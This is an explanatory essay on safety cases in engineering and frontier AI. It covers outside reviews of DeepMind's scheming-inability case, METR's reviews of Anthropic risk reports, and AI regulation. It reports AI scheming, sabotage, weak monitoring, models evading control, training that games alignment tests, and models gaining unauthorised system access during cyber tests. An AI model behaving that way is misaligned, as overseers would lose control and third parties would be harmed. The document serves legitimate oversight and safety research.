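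A safety case for the infusion pump could contain some common fallacies. "No hospital has reported an overdose, so there have been none" doesn't follow, because overdoses can go unreported. "Every part passed its test, so the pump is safe" doesn't follow either, because parts that work properly on their own can be dangerous in combination, as the Nimrod's duct and valve were. "All manufacturers use this sensor" may be true, but the other pumps could have the same defect.

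The study covered three safety cases, which is too few to show how common fallacies are across industry. Deciding whether a passage is fallacious also takes judgement, since an omitted step may be obvious to a specialist. A safe system can have a badly argued safety case, so the study doesn't show that the three systems were dangerous.

Checking for fallacies would also have missed some of the worst errors in the Nimrod safety case. A working fire suppression system in the bay would have been a good reason to worry less about fire, so the reasoning was fine, but the bay didn't have one.

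### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) and other papers, she argues that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

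For example, an engineer who has to show that the pump never gives an overdose might test only ordinary doses. A colleague whose job is to cause an overdose would soon try pressing two buttons at once. Both may be honest and equally skilled. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that writing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

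Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, reject some of the criticism because it assumes engineers write the case only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

Other engineers doubted that safety cases were any worse than the alternatives. One contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, knew of companies that submitted the same arguments about the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators that require safety cases. They saw no difference in how assessors approached the two, and no systematic bias. This is one person's observation, and it concerns assessors more than the people who write safety cases, who worry Leveson most.

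A participant in the same discussion restated her claim as a comparison: regulators who rely on safety cases are more likely to approve an unsafe system than regulators who check that developers took specified precautions. The participant was willing to believe this but thought "confirmation bias" was the wrong name for the reason. This comparison could be tested, because both kinds of regulation exist. Inspectors who check for specified precautions have a bias too, since they may never consider a hazard that isn't on their checklist.

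Leveson also objects that nobody has shown that safety cases work. Habli and colleagues reply that people could say the same of every safety activity. This is a fair reason not to single out safety cases, but it doesn't give regulators a reason to require them, and they are expensive.

The dispute now extends to AI. Feakins and colleagues report that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and would prefer that developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case is supposed to involve collecting evidence about risk throughout development, but they agree that a case written to confirm a decision already made has little value.

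### Counter-cases and risk cases

The easiest remedy for confirmation bias is to ask the people writing a safety case to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt their own argument. This works best when they want to find problems. The Nimrod team was sure the aircraft was safe, so it would probably have recorded a few minor doubts and answered them.

Another remedy is to have someone else write a counter-case, which argues that the system is too dangerous. Researchers have tried this on one of Google DeepMind's safety cases for AI. The people writing the counter-case need access to the evidence and a reason to use it. QinetiQ had access, but it seems to have had little reason to hold up an important customer's project. A company could give its critics a reason by basing part of their pay on how many serious problems they find that the safety case's writers later accept.

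Critics can also be biased, because someone paid to find danger may exaggerate it. A decision-maker who reads both documents must still work out who is right, but the disagreements at least show where to look. If one side writes that the bay has a fire suppression system and the other that it has none, someone can inspect the bay.

People use the term "risk case" for two different things, which has caused some confusion. Haddon-Cave wanted the Ministry to rename its safety cases "risk cases", to remind authors that they were managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also wanted them to be shorter, easier to understand and written in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would still have had only one document.

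In 2024, Clymer and colleagues recommended that evaluators of AI systems read a safety case alongside a risk case, a second document arguing that the risk is too high. The risk case is meant to counter the bias that Leveson describes, and it may be especially useful for AI because developers have strong commercial reasons to release their models.

Feakins and colleagues object that Clymer and colleagues gave the idea little detail, that the Ministry of Defence had considered risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were supposed to replace safety cases, not accompany them. The first objection is reasonable. The other two apply to Haddon-Cave's proposal and have little bearing on whether an opposing argument would help. Clymer and colleagues could answer those two by calling their document a counter-case.

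The Ministry kept the old name but adopted some of what Haddon-Cave wanted. Under the Military Aviation Authority's manual, the commander or manager responsible for operating an aircraft now owns its safety case. Reviewers ask how much the end users contributed, when someone last compared the documents with how crews use the aircraft, and which safeguards are weak. These questions might well have exposed the error about the duct. It is harder to establish whether the new arrangements have prevented accidents.

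### Evidence from the North Sea

British offshore oil and gas is the obvious place to look for an effect on accidents. HSE's interim evaluation came out in 1995, too early to show whether disasters had become rarer.

The years since then don't settle the matter either. In the 30 years after the regulations took effect in 1993, no fire or explosion on a British installation killed 50 people. Suppose the 225 existing installations had carried on without safety cases, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of such a disaster, the level HSE proposed as the limit of what is tolerable. The expected number in 30 years would be:

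225 × 30 / 5,000 = 1.35

If safety cases did nothing, the chance of thirty years without a disaster would be e^−1.35, or about 26 per cent. If they halved the risk, it would be about 51 per cent. The second figure is only about twice the first, so an observer who started out undecided should lean only slightly towards thinking safety cases helped.

Smaller incidents are more frequent, so they provide better statistics, but the records changed at the same time as the law. HSE's database of oil and gas leaks begins in October 1992, so it has no comparable figures for the years before the regulations. New rules for reporting injuries applied offshore from 1996.

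Several other reforms followed Piper Alpha. Regulations made in 1989 required operators to fit emergency valves to pipelines, which dealt directly with one of the reasons the fire had grown. Responsibility for offshore safety moved from the Department of Energy to HSE in 1991, and separate regulations on fire and explosion followed in 1995. Even a large fall in accidents could have come from any of these reforms, or from managers frightened by the 167 deaths.

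There is better evidence that safety cases changed the installations themselves, since many operators had to commit to major improvements before HSE would accept their cases. Some operators would probably have made the improvements anyway. But inspectors can see a new fire wall or a better refuge, and engineers can estimate how many lives it might save.

### Norway and the United States

The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster reported that between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. American rules were largely prescriptive at the time, so supporters of safety cases could cite the difference as evidence in their favour.

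The European waters in this comparison include Norway's. Norway also sets safety goals and makes companies responsible for meeting them, but its regulator does not formally accept a British-style safety case for each installation. The comparison might therefore show an advantage of goal-setting in general, or it might reflect differences in the work, the influence of trade unions or the quality of the regulators. It also counts individual deaths, many of them from falls, lifting and transport. A country can have few such deaths and still be at risk of a catastrophic explosion.

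A comparison between Britain and Norway would be more informative, because both operate in the North Sea with similar equipment. Equal rates of serious leaks would suggest that formal acceptance by the regulator adds little. But Norwegian companies do much of the same risk analysis under other names, so the comparison would test the British procedure more than the general practice of arguing that a system is safe.

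Results might not carry over to a country with a different regulator. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists among the main published criticisms legal scholar Rena Steinzor's objection that safety cases depend on the surrounding regulatory culture. A regulator that has few engineers, or that companies routinely take to court, might be unable to challenge a weak case.

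### Studies across industries

NASA paid for two reviews covering more than one industry. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described 12 uses of assurance cases and the methods available for evaluating them. *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), by the same researchers, examined effectiveness. It drew on a survey of more than 50 publications and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners, and set out the evidence for and against seven benefits that supporters claim. It helps clarify what a safety case is supposed to improve, but it reviews other people's evidence and opinions and includes no new measurements of accident rates.

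The 2018 study of practitioners interviewed nine people who worked on safety-critical software. They generally found assurance cases helpful for explaining safety arguments and managing safety problems across specialities, but complained about poor software tools and a shortage of experienced staff. People who use assurance cases every day know a lot about their practical problems, but can't observe how many accidents would have happened without them. People who thought assurance cases were useless may also have been less likely to use them.

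In 2016, Mark Sujan and colleagues reviewed how six British industries use safety cases, to see whether health care should adopt them. Clymer and colleagues cite this review when they introduce safety cases to AI developers. The review shows that safety cases are widely used, but Sujan and colleagues called for more research on their effectiveness and cost. They thought safety cases might be more useful to hospitals for explaining risks than for proving to a regulator that the risks were acceptable.

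Researchers could learn more without waiting for disasters. To test Leveson's main claim directly, they could give two groups of engineers the same design with known faults, ask one group for a safety case and the other for a list of ways the design could kill someone, and count how many faults each group found. A regulator about to require safety cases for thousands of similar buildings could phase in the requirement in random order and compare how many serious defects owners found and repaired in each group. Fewer remaining defects would not prove fewer deaths, but researchers could measure the difference in defects within a few years.

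## Outside reviews of AI developers' safety cases

Six outside reviewers examined the safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro and tried to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends. They worked almost entirely from published documents and reported their findings in April 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. In a risk report, a developer assesses the risk from its own models and argues that the risk is acceptable. METR saw private material and eventually worked inside Anthropic.

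### DeepMind's argument about Gemini

Google DeepMind wanted to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. This is an inability argument, like the cyber template described earlier, so DeepMind did not have to show that the model's goals were good. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the argument has two branches:

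- To cause severe harm, a model with bad goals would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and what setting it is in. DeepMind supported this with published research and its own analysis of threats.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. DeepMind supported this with tests on proxy tasks.

Write H for "the model can cause severe harm by scheming", S for "it has the stealth" and A for "it has the awareness". The argument is then:

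H → (S ∧ A)

¬S ∨ ¬A

Therefore ¬H

The argument is deductive, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise or ask what its terms mean, and the reviewers did both.

### How the six reviewers worked

Each reviewer spent about one day a week on the project for three months, or about four person-months for all the reviewers combined. Between them they knew about system safety, machine learning, AI evaluation and governance, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

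The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not influence one another. They then checked its scope and logic, drew their own model of the system, worked out how it might cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote counter-cases. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped to create. Some of their findings are therefore departures from its conventions that a reviewer from another tradition might not count as faults.

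The first reading revealed many of the main problems. With closer contact, the reviewers could have sent the case back then and asked for the missing information. Instead, they spent much of their time reconstructing that information. They also noticed at the end that they had not followed up some of their early doubts, such as whether a model might be able to scheme partially or only in some situations.

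### Undefined terms and missing analysis

DeepMind's top-level claim was that a model X in a deployment Y "could not cause severe harm" whatever its goals were. The paper did not define severe harm. In other work, DeepMind had written that society should decide where to draw the line. The reviewers answered that until society does, the developer has to state what scale of harm its safety case covers. To continue the review, they defined severe harm themselves as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

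The claim was also broader than the argument for it. Read literally, the claim covers harm from human misuse and honest mistakes, while the paper is mostly about scheming. The abstract described the model as "almost certainly incapable" of the harm, which is weaker than "could not".

The paper did not fully describe what the placeholders X and Y stood for. The reviewers could not tell whether the claim concerned the model alone or the model with its memory, tools and safeguards. The deployment was "internal", which might mean Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Search and Gmail. The reviewers modelled the system as 11 components, including the people who assign tasks and the people who can stop the work. DeepMind had tested only one of these, the language model. Tools and stored memories could give the whole system knowledge that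 the model did not show in a test.

DeepMind described three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions. It published no hazard log, no ratings of likelihood and severity, and no argument that the list was complete. It may have had such documents, but the reviewers didn't see any. Their own analysis included a danger that can arise even if the AI has no bad goals, in which staff hand over more and more work to AI until nobody understands the system well enough to notice a fault.

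DeepMind had listed several defeaters, or reasons to doubt its own argument, but still expected the case to hold. It did not estimate the risk from these doubts or explain why that risk was acceptable, so the reviewers could not treat them as residual doubts.

### The premise about human oversight

DeepMind's claim that harm requires exceptional stealth depends on another claim, that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. It reasoned that oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI model under similar oversight would need similar skill. DeepMind labelled the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning, with no worked examples.

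The reviewers offered two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, because people had access to a powerful system and the ordinary checks failed.

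The CrowdStrike outage contradicts the premise as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, so DeepMind could narrow the premise to deliberate harm. It would then need evidence that companies are better at stopping sabotage than at catching mistakes, and its paper gives no case studies of either.

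The reviewers also found little support for the awareness requirement. They judged that the research DeepMind cited shows that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but not that a "basic" level is the minimum needed for severe harm.

### Weighing the tests and arguing the other side

Two of the reviewers examined how strongly DeepMind's test results supported its claims. For each claim, they asked whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They answered in words rather than numbers because any probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

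The two reviewers judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked exceptional stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use. Their judgments on situational awareness followed the same pattern. As with the pump's dose tests, the evidence supported the claim about what the testers measured much better than the more important claim about actual use. The reviewers found that the exercise made them examine the evidence more closely, but that the ratings were not directly useful.

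The team also wrote three counter-cases:

- The tests cannot support the conclusion. They were narrow and overlapped, and DeepMind had not shown that the model was trying its best. They recorded behaviour on particular tasks, while the conclusion is that an ability is absent.
- DeepMind relies too much on human oversight, which its paper barely describes. AI systems can produce more work than people can review, many copies can make the same mistake, and tired overseers may trust them too readily.
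- Tests of a product are not enough by themselves. Aviation and nuclear regulators also expect evidence about the organisation and how it works.

How much these criticisms matter depends on how DeepMind used the safety case. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, but could not establish whether DeepMind had used it to make one or had published it as research. A research paper needs no hazard log, though it should still define its main terms. The reviewers praised the clear argument and DeepMind's decision to publish its tests, and they attributed many of the gaps to the state of the field.

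### METR's first reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report and a draft of its internal review, answered written questions and let METR interview staff.

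METR had similar access for its next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. It saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the risk report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would help in some places.

In May 2026, METR (2026) was much more critical of another Anthropic report, in which the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development in any field. Some of the evidence came from a survey of how people used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents and too coarse a set of answer options, and that people tend to answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".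 In its argument, Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because its own tests had since suggested that the model could not do such research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. A reviewer could not have used the second reason before release, because it depended on the model having been in use for some time. Anthropic planned changes to the report, but METR still wrote in its updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), that the conclusion lacked adequate support.

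### The October 2026 review

The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supports its conclusion with eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities.
2. Known misalignment would cause little harm on average.
3. Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts, and that Anthropic has missed, would cause little harm on average.
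5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the kind in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has considered the threats well enough.
8. The risk that someone deliberately gave a model bad goals is low.

By its own account, Anthropic had only modest confidence that its safeguards would work in the worst case. The argument depends heavily on the claims that the models lack covert abilities and that severe misalignment would have been noticed.

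Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026). They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

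Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. After reading examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

It is becoming harder to show that a model's capabilities are limited. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, one of the main models in the August report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model did so well that METR could not use the tasks to find the limits of its abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Software skill is different from covert ability, but a reviewer who relies on limits to either needs tests hard enough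 for the model to fail some of them.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review but removed nothing. METR made small changes to the wording and method in response to Anthropic's comments, but did not change its conclusions.

### More access and more redactions

Five days before that review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Outside evaluators could examine this information and publish their evidence and conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave the team equipment and office space but could still require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants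 s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over publication.

The first results, published on 5 November, concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews with staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

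Readers can check only part of the reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four developers. METR stated in that report that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

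METR also used its new access to review another part of the August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public wording was accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close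 the estimate was to 2.

### Comparing the reviews

| | Review of DeepMind's case, April 2026 | METR's misalignment review, October 2026 | METR's research speed-up assessment, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Published papers and brief contact with DeepMind | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal report, company data and about 15 interviews |
| Time | About 4 person-months | "Relatively lightweight" | About 6 person-months |
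| Developer's control over the text | Could comment on a draft | Could veto or redact | Could redact non-public information |
| Method | Step-by-step criticism of the argument | Judgement of the report's argument and evidence | METR's own analysis of company data |
| Timing | Almost a year after the safety case | About three months after the date assessed | Almost four months after the date assessed in the risk report |

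The DeepMind reviewers had the least access, but nearly everything they relied on is public. METR learned far more in November, but readers can check less of it.

None of these reviews came in time to affect the original decision to use the models. DeepMind expected its case to cover immediate successors for about four months, so the case had expired long before the review appeared. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models in October, but by 1 September it had already evaluated a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic (2025) described the 2025 pilot as "not currently load-bearing" under its safety policy, meaning that no decision under the policy depended on it.

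METR has had more effect on the documents. It reviewed versions of the Opus 4.6 report dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later one (METR, 2026). A bad review would not necessarily stop a model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers a dispute over Anthropic's current policy. The critic Nathan Calvin complained that the company had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

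### What documents cannot show

Outsiders can find gaps in an argument by reading it closely, without private information. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* examined whether developers had considered that bad behaviour might spread between copies of a model while they are in use. Meta's report did not mention this danger. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview discussed it but left it out of the later sections that assessed the overall risk.

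Reviewers will find it hard to tell from a document whether the records behind it are complete. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and that staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR. The missed transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

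METR reviewed the risk report on Opus 4.6 in February and March. Even a careful reading of the report could not have uncovered an incident that Anthropic did not know about. METR later asked for the raw transcripts, and this request exposed the problem before anyone at METR had read them.

A document may also describe a safeguard too generously. Three days after publishing its risk update for Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that testers acting as attackers had tested one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. An outside reader of the first version would have had no reason to suspect that the testing was partial.

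A reviewer that runs some tests itself depends less on the developer, but still depends on it. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Mythos 5.1 for its evaluation of the model. It still relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks talk of verification is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that developers' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Even a good score on an alignment test is ambiguous, because training may simply have taught the model to do well on that test. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators' work too,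 and developers would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators.

### Is it the same system?

A reviewer also needs to know that the system they assessed is the one people are using. SecureBio found with GPT-6.2 Astra that variants of one model can behave very differently depending on their safeguards. A reviewer who tests a model over the internet sees only its answers and cannot tell directly which version produced them.

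There are several technical proposals for proving that a developer is running the model that was reviewed. The simplest uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that identifies a file. Changing even one of the numbers that make up a trained model would change its hash. The developer could give the reviewer the reviewed model's hash, and an inspector could later compare it with the hash of the file on the company's servers. A match shows that the files are the same, but not that the servers are running that file, or running it with the same filters and tools.

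Remote attestation deals with part of this problem. A security chip in the server records which software the server loads and signs the record with a secret key, so an outsider can check it. The record has to cover the filters, instructions and tools as well as the model, and the outsider has to trust the chip's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof would go further by letting a developer prove mathematically that a certain answer came from a certain model without revealing the model. Producing such a proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, so it is impractical for every request to a large model.

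Spot checks would be cheaper. The developer would keep a complete log of requests and answers that it could not alter later, and the reviewer would rerun a random sample on the model they had assessed. If 1 per cent of the answers came from a different version, the chance that a sample of 300 included at least one of them would be:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The reviewer would still have to recognise the odd answer, which can be difficult because a model's wording is partly random and different chips give slightly different results.

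### What a reviewer's agreement adds

The value of a reviewer's agreement depends on how likely they would be to agree if the developer were wrong. Suppose a reader is 80 per cent confident in a developer's conclusion, or odds of 4 to 1, and then a reviewer agrees with it. If the reviewer accepts 95 per cent of correct conclusions and 20 per cent of wrong ones, agreement is 4.75 times as likely when the conclusion is correct, so the reader's odds rise to 19 to 1, or 95 per cent confidence. If the reviewer instead accepts 90 per cent of wrong conclusions, the reader's confidence rises only to about 81 per cent.

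METR's agreement in October is closer to the second case, since METR was not confident that it would have detected a higher risk. Its agreement in May added more, because METR had its own evidence from testing the model. An outsider who only rereads the developer's evidence is in much the same position as QinetiQ, which relied on other people's work when it signed off the Nimrod's safety case.

A reviewer might also agree too easily for personal or financial reasons. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. However, METR takes no payment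 from Anthropic for these assessments and has repeatedly called its evidence inadequate, which a reviewer anxious to please would probably avoid. METR still accepted the conclusion that risk was low in May, October and November, but this doesn't show whether it was too compliant, because an honest reviewer would also have accepted the conclusion if the risk really was low.

How far a reviewer's agreement extends also depends on the reviewer's reasons. In October METR relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, so its verdict gives little support to Anthropic's claims about monitoring and alignment training. Redwood Research took a similar position on Mythos Preview. It doubted how much Anthropic's alignment assessment showed, but thought a model of that level was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any case. These two opinions should count for less than two independent ones, because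 both depend on the models being no more capable than they seemed. Neither would apply to a much more capable model, even with the same safeguards.

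## What AI law requires developers to record and submit

Anthropic voluntarily showed METR its unpublished evidence, but developers of frontier AI also have legal duties to document how they manage the risk of a disaster. The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) already apply. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Only the EU's rules come close to requiring developers to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

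### The EU code of practice

The AI Act states its duties in general terms, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out steps that developers of general-purpose models can take to comply. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign and must show that it complies in another way. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers that do not sign may get more requests for information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

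Signatories to the code write two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework covers the company's procedures. Its purpose is to ensure that the risks from the company's models "are acceptable", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the code. The Safety and Security Model Report covers a particular model and is closer to a safety case.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet both the code and SB 53. OpenAI records the results of its risk assessments in the model report. It also documents why it considers the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had similarly recommended stating what behaviour would invalidate the case. But OpenAI does not commit to linking each claim to its evidence, so a reviewer might still have to reconstruct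 the reasoning.

The developer largely decides what "acceptable" means. For most risks, OpenAI defines three tiers of capability. A model reaches the top tier for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI commits not to release a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but gives no figure for those levels.

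The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models rather than AI systems, whereas a safety case covers a system in a stated setting. The two overlap in practice because a developer would struggle to justify the risk from a powerful model without describing the safeguards around it. In many cases, the chapter also expects developers to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

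Signatories to the code must bring in independent evaluators for a new model unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Kodama and Chen report that the code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release. Evaluators should also get enough computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model with few safeguards. For comparison, METR had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1.

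The developer must keep the model report up to date. OpenAI has committed to revising its report if it has reason to think that something, such as further training or a serious incident, has seriously undermined its basis for accepting the risk. It also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. If major models come out about every 110 days, as a source cited by Gomez and colleagues estimated, a model's successor will often be released before the first six-month check.

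artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's enforcement powers, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. A recall is the nearest equivalent to a nuclear regulator's power to withhold permission, but it happens after the model is released.

### California and New York

SB 53 applies to developers that have used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Its stricter duties apply to "large" developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, works with outsiders and protects its models from theft. It can choose most of the content, but must then follow the framework. British offshore law has a similar rule for safety cases, but the regulator must accept the safety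 case first.

The governor of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely resembles SB 53 but requires more detail. A large developer's framework must describe how it handles ten subjects, including:

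- the thresholds at which a model might pose a catastrophic risk
- the measures the developer takes in response
- how it reviews those measures before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- its use of third parties to assess the risk and the measures

Under both laws, a large developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model. In it, the developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers must also submit summaries of the risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to an office in the Department of Financial Services in New York.

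New York defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. This sets the size of the harm, which DeepMind's safety case had left open, but neither state sets a maximum acceptable probability. A developer that accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an incident each year could comply, as long as it followed its own framework and did not mislead anyone.

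New York law prohibits developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Keeping the full text would let investigators recover the redacted evidence later, though people reading the document on the day of release wouldn't see it.

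Deadlines for reporting incidents differ widely. If a model escaped its developer's control and someone died as a result, the developer would have 10 days to report the death under the EU code, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California and New York both require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code also requires a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report would be more useful than the first notice for updating a safety case, because it might show which claim had been wrong.

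New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced the enforcement unit on 17 November and that large developers can already register. A developer that fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

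### The documents compared with a safety case

| | Safety case | EU code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A stated system is safe enough for a stated use and setting | The risks from the model are acceptable | No overall claim about safety |
| Reasoning | An argument from the evidence to the claim | A justification for accepting the risk | A description of procedures |
| Evidence | Analyses and test results, each supporting a claim | Model evaluations and other information about risk | Published summaries of risk assessments |
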